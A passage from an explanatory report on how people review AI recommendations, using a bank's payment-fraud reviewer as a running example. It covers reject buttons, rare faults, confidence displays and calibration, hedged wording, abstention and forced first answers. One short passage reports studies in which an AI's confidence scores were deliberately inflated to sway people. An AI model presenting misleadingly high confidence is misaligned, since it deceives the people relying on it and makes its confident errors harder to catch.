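| Payments she refers | – | 462 |

With a third answer available, she makes far fewer mistakes of both kinds, though she is no better at spotting fraud. This helps only if someone else examines the 462 payments she postpones, about 55 of which are fraudulent. If her colleague assumes that she has already checked them and approves them all, a total of 77 fraudulent payments go out, nearly twice as many as with two buttons.

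Some systems let people request advice as well as accept or reject it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half of the pairs and could request it with a keypress for the others. They followed the advice more when they had requested it. They probably asked about the pairs they found hardest, so this doesn't necessarily mean they were less careful.

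In another experiment, people followed the AI less when they could request a rating of how similar the faces were than when the rating was shown from the start. In a third, the AI's answer appeared only if it contradicted the person's own first answer. People then followed it less and were more confident when they rejected wrong advice. None of these arrangements significantly changed overall performance. Kokje and colleagues conclude that holding advice back can reduce over-reliance but also increase under-reliance.

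People may accept more recommendations if they can edit them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and that they forecast better as a result. Being allowed to make small changes was enough, and allowing larger ones made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control but not necessarily much.

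Those experiments addressed under-reliance, since people were rejecting an algorithm that would have helped them. They don't show whether editing helps people catch a faulty recommendation. At the bank, editing might make them less likely to catch one, because a reviewer who has corrected the reference number on a fraudulent payment could feel that she has dealt with the payment.

No published experiment appears to have varied only the number of answers available to people reviewing an AI's recommendations. Kokje and colleagues changed when people saw the advice, and Dietvorst and colleagues changed whether people could modify it. The belief that a yes-or-no choice alone makes people careless is therefore supported more by argument than by evidence.

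### Extra work for rejecting

Rejecting an AI's answer can take more work than accepting it, even when the two buttons are the same size. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Participants saw a figure and judged whether it was correct. Some only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type the correct one. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, in which four of the AI's figures were wrong.

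People who had to type corrections flagged fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures, as you would expect if they were avoiding work, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028), but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for factors such as age and attitudes to AI. So the extra work made people less inclined to flag figures (a higher c), but there is no sign that it made them worse at telling wrong figures from correct ones (a lower d′).

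Beck and colleagues say the tendency to avoid work was weak. The accuracy results also limit how strong it could have been. People saw four wrong figures for every three correct ones, so accuracy could rise only if the percentage-point drop in needless corrections was at least a third larger than the rise in accepted errors.

One possible reason is that people who had to type the correct figure looked it up, and dropped their objection if it matched the AI's. The extra step may therefore discourage mistaken rejections as well as legitimate ones. That tradeoff would be bad for the bank if missing a fraud costs far more than delaying an honest payment.

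The type of error mattered much more than the extra typing. People caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules. In one table, only 21% of people accepted the AI's correct figure. It looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and changing the buttons wouldn't teach them that.

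A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect either. Shaw and Nave found that rewards helped, but they rewarded every correct answer and gave immediate feedback. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 only to the most accurate 10% and gave no immediate feedback, so most people had little reason to expect the money. The task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help. People spent about 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly.

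Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptics were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also made more needless corrections. Scepticism helps when four of every seven figures are wrong, but it might not when errors are rare.

If the extra work discourages people from flagging errors, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the flagged ones. An employer could also add work to approving, for instance by asking for a written reason for each choice.

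Rejecting an AI's advice can have consequences that don't appear on the screen. Some clinicians in the study by Mastrianni and colleagues worried that ignoring an AI's recommendation could lead to legal trouble or make their teammates distrust them. A surgical resident said, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". A hospital can reduce the risk of overriding the AI only by deciding in advance who is liable when a doctor does so.

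### Rare faults

The AI was wrong in 25% to 57% of cases in the experiments by Benk and Miller, Mastrianni and colleagues, and Beck and colleagues. A bank probably wouldn't keep a system that was wrong so often, so these experiments may make people look more careful than they would be at work.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Their targets are rarer than those in most experiments. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Use-inspired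 basic research in medical image perception*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rarity of targets mainly changes people's criterion and has much less effect on their sensitivity. In a leading account, searchers have two thresholds, one for how much evidence they need to call something a target and another for how long they look before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence, so they miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms.

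A worked example shows why they might do this. Suppose that screeners miss 7% of weapons and wrongly stop 7% of safe bags when half of all bags contain a weapon. Weapons then become rare, and the screeners' misses rise to 30% while their d′ stays the same. Their false alarms must fall to about 0.8%. For every 1,000 bags, 10 of them with a weapon, the two criteria give these results:

| | Old criterion (c = 0) | New criterion (c = 0.95) |
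|---|---|---|
| Weapons missed | 0.7 | 3 |
| Safe bags stopped | 69 | 8 |
| Total mistakes | 70 | 11 |

The new criterion causes far fewer mistakes in total, but it is the worse choice if missing a weapon is more than about 27 times as bad as stopping a safe bag, as it surely is at an airport.

The effect also means that a reviewer may catch a smaller share of a better AI's faults, though that doesn't make the better AI more dangerous overall. If an AI makes 500 faults per 1,000 recommendations and the reviewer misses 7% of them, 35 get through, whereas if it makes 10 and the reviewer misses 30%, three get through. But a manager who expects the reviewer to catch 93% of faults, because that was the rate when faults were common, will badly overestimate how reliable the review is.

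Adding more reviewers may not help. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students classified white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students did even worse. If each person independently spots a blast with probability p, the chance that at least two of three people spot it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

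This is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Letting either of two reviewers stop a payment would catch more frauds. If each reviewer independently misses 51% of frauds, only 26% get past both. This rule also produces more false alarms, and its benefit shrinks if both reviewers overlook the same frauds.

#### Doubts about the effect

The low-prevalence effect may depend on whether people get feedback on their answers. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time. When one kind of item became rare and people got no feedback, they began to count more borderline items as that kind, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. When they were told whether each answer was right, they became stricter. In a task with blast cells, feedback made both novices and experts more reluctant to report rare blasts, while rarity without feedback caused no significant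 shift.

The effect might be weaker for a reviewer at a bank, who seldom hears about the frauds she missed, but she probably knows that fraud is rare. The students in the experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed got no feedback in the main part of the task, but the researchers told them what share of the cells were blasts. When blasts were rare, the students still missed about half of them. People's expectations seem to matter, whether they come from feedback or from an employer.

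Two other explanations would call for different remedies. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get into the habit of pressing the "absent" key and do so too soon. Someone who has pressed Approve fifty times in a row might do the same, and a few seconds to undo the decision could help her. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. A reviewer whose mind has wandered would benefit more from a break than from a new button.

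In all these studies, people searched for something themselves, without an AI recommendation. A recommendation to release the payment could strengthen the expectation that nothing is wrong, while a warning could direct attention to the few cases that matter. The size of the effect on an approval screen is therefore uncertain.

#### Making faults seem more common

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people detected more rare targets only when the researchers mixed in short bursts of trials with many targets and gave feedback on those trials. This method also increased false alarms, so it probably lowered c without making people better at telling targets from everything else.

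Epping and colleagues found a similar benefit in ordinary labelling work on DiagnosUs, which mixes in images with known answers, tells people whether they got those right, and ranks them by the results. When blasts made up half of these images instead of 20%, people missed fewer blasts among the images that still needed labels, even though 20% of those were blasts in both cases. Misses and false alarms became more evenly balanced.

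The bank could do the same by planting fake frauds among the payments and telling the reviewer afterwards which ones she had caught. This would deliberately make fraud look more common than it is, and it would stop more honest payments. It may also be no better than employing another reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concludes that planting extra cases in breast screening does not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

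### The case for two buttons

Many decisions, such as whether to send a payment or whether to give a transfusion, have only two possible final outcomes. A reviewer who answers "probably fine" leaves the decision to someone else, and in an emergency there may be nobody to ask. Even at the bank, referring 462 of 2,000 payments would take up much of another person's day.

Yes-or-no answers are also easier to audit, because a bank that plants errors can count the rejections. With free-text comments, someone first has to decide whether "looks a bit odd but OK" counts as catching a fault. Probabilities avoid this problem, but reviewers use the scale differently, so the bank would need enough cases with known answers to correct each reviewer's estimates.

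A yes-or-no choice leaves a clear record of who approved what. Without one, three people could each express mild doubt about a payment, let it through, and later say they never authorised it. But a signature is evidence of responsibility only if the person who signed had the time and information to refuse. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed claim denials in batches, so it is doubtful that they did.

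The bank could combine the two formats by asking the reviewer to rate how suspicious a payment is from 0 to 100, then applying a published rule to decide whether to release it. The record would still end in a yes or no, but it would also show who set the threshold. If the bank released everything below 40 to save time, it could not blame a reviewer who had rated a fraudulent payment at 35.

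## Do confidence displays point people to the errors?

If the bank's reviewer rates each payment from 0 to 100, the bank learns how suspicious she is. A confidence display shows her how sure the AI is, so that she can spend her time on the payments most likely to be bad. This helps only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong and she looks harder when its confidence is low. She might instead check low-confidence payments as before and look less at the rest.

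### What makes a score useful

An AI is well calibrated if it is right about as often as its confidence scores imply. Suppose three AIs each split their recommendations equally among three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy of a well-calibrated AI | Accuracy of an overconfident AI | Accuracy of an underconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
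| 95% | 95% | 80% | 99% |

Researchers often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, then calculate

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The result is 0 for the first AI, about 17 percentage points for the second, and about 10 for the third. It doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

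A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a reviewer find errors. If an AI is right 99% of the time and attaches 99% to every recommendation, its calibration error is zero, but the reviewer can't tell which 1% are wrong. She also needs the score to discriminate, meaning that wrong recommendations get lower scores than correct ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance, called the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 if the scores are no better than guessing and 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The overconfident AI in the table discriminates as well as many calibrated ones, because its accuracy still rises with its score.

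The cost-of-checking model shows how much it is worth for confidence ratings to separate faulty recommendations from correct ones. In the earlier example, 1% of recommendations are faulty, finding a fault saves 200, and a check costs 2 and succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose the AI marks 100 of 1,000 recommendations as low confidence, and 8 of the 10 faulty ones are among them.

| | Share faulty | Expected gain from a check | Faults caught by checking the whole group |
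|---|---|---|---|
| **All 1,000, with no display** | 1% | 1.6 | 8 |
| **100 with low confidence** | 8% | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| **900 with high confidence** | 0.2% | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Without the display, checking isn't worthwhile, because each check costs 2 and saves an average of 1.6. With it, the reviewer can check only the 100 low-confidence recommendations, which costs 200, saves 1,280 and catches 64% of all the faults. But if low confidence were unrelated to faults, those 100 recommendations would contain only one fault. Each check would still save an average of only 1.6, so the display would give her no reason to check anything.

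### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. Designers usually set it to miss as few faults as possible, so it often goes off when nothing is wrong, and people start ignoring it. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. A likelihood alarm adds stages, such as yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. An automated system inspected 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. Students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container, while also doing arithmetic as a second task. The system came in several versions that differed only in how finely they graded their alerts. All versions gave 68 alerts and were equally good at detecting faults.

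| | Alerts that were right | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---|
| **One alert colour: red** | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| **Two alert colours: red** | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| **Two alert colours: yellow** | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| **Three alert colours: red** | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| **Three alert colours: amber** | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| **Three alert colours: yellow** | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with graded alerts repaired fewer sound containers. With no other information about the containers, they could only guess which alerts of the same colour were real. If they did guess, these figures imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 with one alert colour, 1.3 with two and 1.6 with three, close to the system's 1.7. Finer grading therefore gave students more of the information the system had detected.

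But the number of missed faults didn't fall significantly, and the scoring may explain why. Students lost two points for either kind of mistake, so it made sense to ignore any alert less than 50% likely to be right. In the version with two alert colours, about half of the faulty containers had a yellow warning, and ignoring those warnings was the best policy. A bank that loses far more from a fraud than from a delay would want its reviewer to act on yellow warnings too.

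Wiczorek and colleagues also suggest that students with three alert colours may have treated yellow as green. If so, they were using the display as an on-off alarm with a better threshold, and the extra colours themselves added little.

In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer found that when people in high-risk situations could look for more information before acting, they did so more often if their alarm system was prone to false alarms. They rechecked more both when the alarm sounded and when it didn't, even though a system that errs towards false alarms seldom misses anything.

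The most practical evidence comes from pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw its confidence change during the flight, and they had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

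That last result suggests the display helped because a pilot can feel whether the aircraft is recovering, so a drop in confidence comes with evidence she can act on. The bank's reviewer may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether she was right to release a payment.

### When people follow the score but decide no better

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers guessed whether people in a census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Each worker guessed first and could then switch to the AI's prediction. Some saw a well-calibrated confidence score, and some had to decide whether to switch without seeing the prediction.

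Workers who saw no confidence score switched to the AI's recommendation about equally often regardless of the AI's confidence. Workers who saw the score switched much more often when it was above 80%, so they were matching their trust to the AI's reliability, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of workers who saw no score.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the same cases were hard for both the AI and the workers. The AI was right 75% of the time and the workers 65%, and the workers were less accurate than the AI even where its confidence was low. They could see from a low score that the AI might be wrong, but they had no better answer. Where the score was high, they usually agreed with the AI already. Each of the eight groups had only nine people, so the experiment could also have been too small to detect a slight improvement.

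The workers couldn't look anything up, whereas the worked example assumes that a check finds 80% of faults. In that example, checking a low-confidence recommendation is worthwhile if the check finds more than 12.5% of faults. The bank's reviewer can probably find that many if she can phone the customer, but perhaps not if she can only reread the screen.

Evidence that people can check may help them more than a confidence score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit from a chart of how much each fact contributed to the AI's prediction, though only nine people saw it.

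### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

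| Average stated confidence | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Improvement in accuracy (percentage points) | People who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 | 26% |

When the AI's confidence scores were ten points too high or too low, participants lost almost half of the benefit of having the AI. They over-relied on the overconfident AI more than on the calibrated one (41% compared with 28%, on the researchers' measure of misuse), and they under-relied more on the underconfident one. Most participants thought the scores were about right.

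In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the miscalibration. People misused the overconfident AI less, but they also lost trust in its predictions and rejected more of its good advice, and their results didn't improve significantly.

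People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated confidence score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people only an AI's confidence score, asked them to judge whether the AI was right, and told them whether it was after each of 50 trials. Accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten with an overconfident AI, and from 62% to 86% with a well-calibrated one.

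Li and Steyvers model this learning with the same kind of formula that Epping and colleagues used to correct a crowd's estimates. Here it converts the AI's stated confidence into the person's estimate of how likely the AI is to be right. The formula has two parameters, the person's baseline trust and how strongly they respond to changes in stated confidence. At the start, these averaged 0.60 and 0.69, so people treated a stated 50% as 65% and a stated 10% as 29%. After each trial, people adjusted both values according to how wrong they had been.

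When Li and Steyvers reversed the confidence scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to adapt, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The other groups also had unusually good conditions for learning. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so each person saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. If 1% of payments are faulty, the bank's reviewer would have to check 2,500 payments to see 25 faults, and someone would have to tell her about each fault.

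### Confidence in words

Chatbots rarely attach a percentage to an answer, so people have to judge how reliable the answer is from its wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Few developers would expect "pretty" and "fairly" to differ so much in their effect.

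Hedges can reduce over-reliance on AI. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's responses included first-person hedges, people had less confidence in it, relied less on its wrong answers and got more questions right.

Without deliberate hedging, an AI's wording may convey little about how likely it is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answer with its usual explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They compared these ratings with the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), which people couldn't see.

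| | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5, multiple choice** | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| **PaLM 2, multiple choice** | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| **GPT-4o, short answers** | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In the equal-variance model of signal detection, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, and an AUC of 0.75 to a d′ of about 1.0. The models' internal figures therefore predicted errors fairly well, but most of that information never reached the reader. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

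Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". To simulate a model that reports its confidence accurately, they analysed only the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's ratings became better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But when people had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make them more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

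That matters more for a doctor, who has to choose another treatment if she rejects the AI's, than for someone who only has to stop a bad payment.

### Less work on confident cases, but no more on doubtful ones

Agarwal and colleagues tested how people use confidence scores when they can check the facts themselves. In the first stage of their fact-checking experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's estimate of the chance that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct judgement. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers had adjusted its estimates to be well calibrated.

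People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. But when the AI gave a statement a 50% chance, so that following it was no better than tossing a coin, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a 50% chance. They can search less and still be reluctant to follow confident estimates if they put too much faith in what they find or already believe. According to Agarwal and colleagues, removing people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting the weight they gave to the AI's information.

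In the second stage, the same people judged some statements with the AI's estimate and others knowing only that about 65% of all the statements were true. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore measure how seeing the estimate changed the time people spent.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Change in time per statement when people saw it |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | 4.4 seconds less |
| 25% to 75% | 1.0 second less (not significant) |
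| Above 75% | 7.0 seconds less |

So people saved time on the confident cases but didn't spend it on the uncertain ones. They had little reason to, because moving on quickly let them finish the experiment sooner. A reviewer on a fixed shift might spend the saved time on uncertain cases, but a bank shouldn't assume she will unless it gives her a reason to.

This lost effort did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people's own information became 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer when the AI's estimate was below 25%, and 0.3 points less likely when it was above 75%. Overall, people were right 72.3% of the time with the AI's estimates and 68.9% without them.

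A much simpler display worked just as well. When every AI estimate was 24%, 57% or 81%, people were right 72.5% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues compare this display to a traffic light, although participants saw percentages, not colours.

If people give the AI too little weight, a designer might inflate its confidence scores to compensate. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which making an AI look more confident than it was improved people's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that any such benefit may fade as people learn that the scores are exaggerated, which Li and Steyvers's participants did within 50 trials. Inflated scores would also make the AI's most confident mistakes harder to question.

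### Errors with high scores

In the worked example, the display leads the reviewer to catch 6.4 faults instead of none, but she never looks at the two faults with high scores. Whether this is an improvement depends on what she would have done without the display, since she would have caught eight if she had been conscientious enough to check everything.

The bank may also want more checking than she does. With the losses from the earlier example (2,000 for the bank and 200 for her), checking a high-scoring payment is worth about 3.6 to the bank, which is more than the check costs, but only 0.4 to her. A well-calibrated display would then give her good reason to skip checks that the bank wants her to make.

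Errors with high confidence scores are more likely to get through, even when the reviewer reads every payment. Suppose she can tell faulty payments from sound ones equally well at every score (d′ = 1.5), a missed fault is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and she sets her criterion to minimise the total harm from her mistakes. Without the display, she uses one criterion for all 1,000 payments, but with it she needs little evidence to reject a low-scoring payment (c = −0.4) and a lot to reject a high-scoring one (c = 2.1).

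| | No display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring faults caught, of 8 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| High-scoring faults caught, of 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Sound payments rejected | 34 | 34 |

The confidence display nearly doubles the number of faults she catches without adding false alarms, but her chance of catching an error the AI is confident about falls from 38% to 9%. This drop happens because she is using the score correctly, which means requiring more proof before she contradicts a confident AI. Laziness and automation bias play no part in it.

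This trade-off is worthwhile if the high scores are as reliable as they look and the errors behind them are ordinary, but not if the worst errors get the highest scores. A fraudster who learns which payments the AI confidently rates as legitimate will copy them, and nobody will be checking those payments. The bank could limit the damage by fully checking a random sample of high-scoring payments, or by planting some of its test frauds among them.

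Experiments give only indirect evidence of how often people catch confident errors. Agarwal and colleagues report accuracy at each score, which combines the AI errors people caught with the correct estimates they wrongly rejected. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's confidence in their own decisions depended more on how certain the AI was than on whether its advice was correct, though both differences were small (about 0.25 and 0.14 points on a seven-point scale). *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident in their own judgement after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

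People don't always defer to a confident AI. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly rejected the AI's confident judgments when it accused someone. A fraud warning is also an accusation, so the reviewer might resist a confident warning about a customer more than a confident recommendation to pay.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI can withhold its recommendation when it's likely to be wrong, instead of showing a low score. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react to this in a series of personal finance decisions. Some participants had an AI that advised on every decision. Others had an AI that abstained on some decisions, and the researchers told them it gave advice selectively.

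People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more advice from the AI that abstained, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that self-perceived experts find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's recommendations with their own views, and that abstention gives them a rest. They accepted less of the constant advice as the session went on, and abstention reduced that decline.

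The AI abstained at random and its advice was equally good in both groups, so the experts were reacting to the abstention itself, not to better advice. But the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people catch errors, because all of the advice was sound. If a real system abstained on the 100 doubtful payments in the worked example, the remaining 900 would still include two faults, and an expert reviewer might be more willing to accept them.

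The reviewer can also say that she doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered obscure questions about films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the AI model so that the advice was almost always wrong.

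In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of questions without an AI and 3% when they could consult one. When the advice appeared automatically, the share they declined fell from 35% to 1%. In another experiment, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 and cut the share of questions they answered correctly from 28% to 10%. Paying people for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones helped somewhat. With reminders of the payment before every question, people with access to the AI declined 8% of questions instead of 2%.

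Because the advice was nearly always wrong, these results can't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" only when the AI had proved reliable. But if an AI recommendation makes reviewers less willing to admit that they are unsure, they may seldom use a third button for referring payments to a colleague. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether a low confidence score beside the AI's answer would restore that willingness.

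### Confidence displays under a deadline

In theory, a deadline makes a good confidence display more valuable. A reviewer with eight hours for 1,000 payments has 29 seconds for each. If she checked only the 100 with low scores, she would have nearly five minutes for each. Even if hurrying halved her chance of finding a fault, checking a low-scoring payment would still gain 6.4, more than its cost of 2.

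No experiment described here compared the same display with and without a time limit. Wiczorek and colleagues gave every participant five seconds, and their results suggest that people can use a few colours in that time, even while doing another task. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had to react before the ice caused a stall. These studies show that graded confidence can help people who are short of time, but not whether it helps them more than it helps people with more time.

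The amount of information on the screen may matter too. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, using a three-level display instead of exact percentages did not reduce accuracy, so a hurried reviewer probably wouldn't lose much by using a simple display. Benk and Miller's results with uncertainty cues showed that more cues don't guarantee better judgement, even without a deadline.

### Whether today's models are calibrated

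Whether a confidence score points people to the errors depends on the model, the task and the method used to get the score. In Steyvers and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on trivia. Those scores came from the models' internal probabilities, which users normally can't see.

Asking a model to state its confidence can give much worse results. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict whether learners would complete each step of a problem correctly. Its stated probabilities were too high by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 points when it had more context. They were almost unrelated to which steps the learners got right, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.10. This doesn't show how GPT-4.1 would rate its own recommendations, because predicting a student's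 mistakes is a different task.

Agarwal and colleagues asked a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probability that each statement was true. With web access, it classified 86.4% of the statements correctly, but many of its probabilities appeared to be rounded. The researchers recalibrated the probabilities before using them, so their results can't be used to judge how accurate the original figures were. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and a model that is well calibrated on trivia may not be well calibrated on payments.

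An organisation can correct miscalibrated scores if it has enough cases with known answers. It groups past recommendations by score, counts how many in each group were right, and displays that share instead of the original score. Recalibration doesn't help if right and wrong recommendations get similar scores. It also requires known outcomes for cases at every confidence level. If the bank's reviewer checks only low-scoring payments, she will miss frauds among the high-scoring ones, and the bank's records will make high scores look more reliable than they are.

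## Do delays, first answers and written reasons restore scrutiny?

A confidence display helps only if the reviewer acts on it, but cognitive forcing requires her to think, or at least wait, before she can accept the AI's recommendation. If the approval screen causes rubber-stamping, adding this requirement should reduce it.

| Remedy | What happens at the bank | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
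| **Wait before the advice** | The reviewer sees the payment at once and the recommendation 30 seconds later | She starts forming her own view and compares the advice with it |
| **Required first answer** | She enters her decision, then sees the AI's | A disagreement makes her look for its cause |
| **Advice on request** | She clicks a button if she wants the recommendation | She may decide without it, and reads it with a question in mind |
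| **Questions about the AI's plan** | She answers a question about what the AI assumed | She looks for a weak step instead of judging a polished result |
| **Written reason** | She types a sentence for every approval or rejection | She may notice that she has no good reason |

These remedies might also work on a reviewer who skips checks to save effort. If she has to wait 30 seconds anyway, she loses no time by spending them on the payment. A written reason can change the sum too. Let a be the effort of making up a reason without looking at the payment, and b the effort of writing one after checking it. In the cost-benefit formula from the second section, checking is now worthwhile when

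p × q × (L − r) > k − (a − b)

In the original example, the benefit of checking was 1.6 and the effort was 2, so she skipped the check. If making up a reason takes 1 unit of effort and writing an honest one takes 0.4, the extra effort of checking falls to 1.4. That is less than the benefit, so she should check. But if she can type "looks fine" either way, a equals b, and checking still takes more effort than it is worth.

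### Three ways to hold back the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed the answers of 199 online workers who tried to make meals healthier. The workers chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a photograph, then a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after waiting 30 seconds, giving their own answer, or clicking to see it.

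| | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI in choosing which ingredient to replace, and the workers who stopped following the AI mostly found the right answer. But workers given cognitive forcing still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. On the stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

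Overall accuracy hardly changed with cognitive forcing. People did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse when it was right. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that people chose the right ingredient on about 72% of those when they saw the advice immediately and 67% with cognitive forcing. If we treat all the decisions as one reviewer's, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 with cognitive forcing and c falls from about 0.5 to 0.2, which means people were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong and also rejected more of it.

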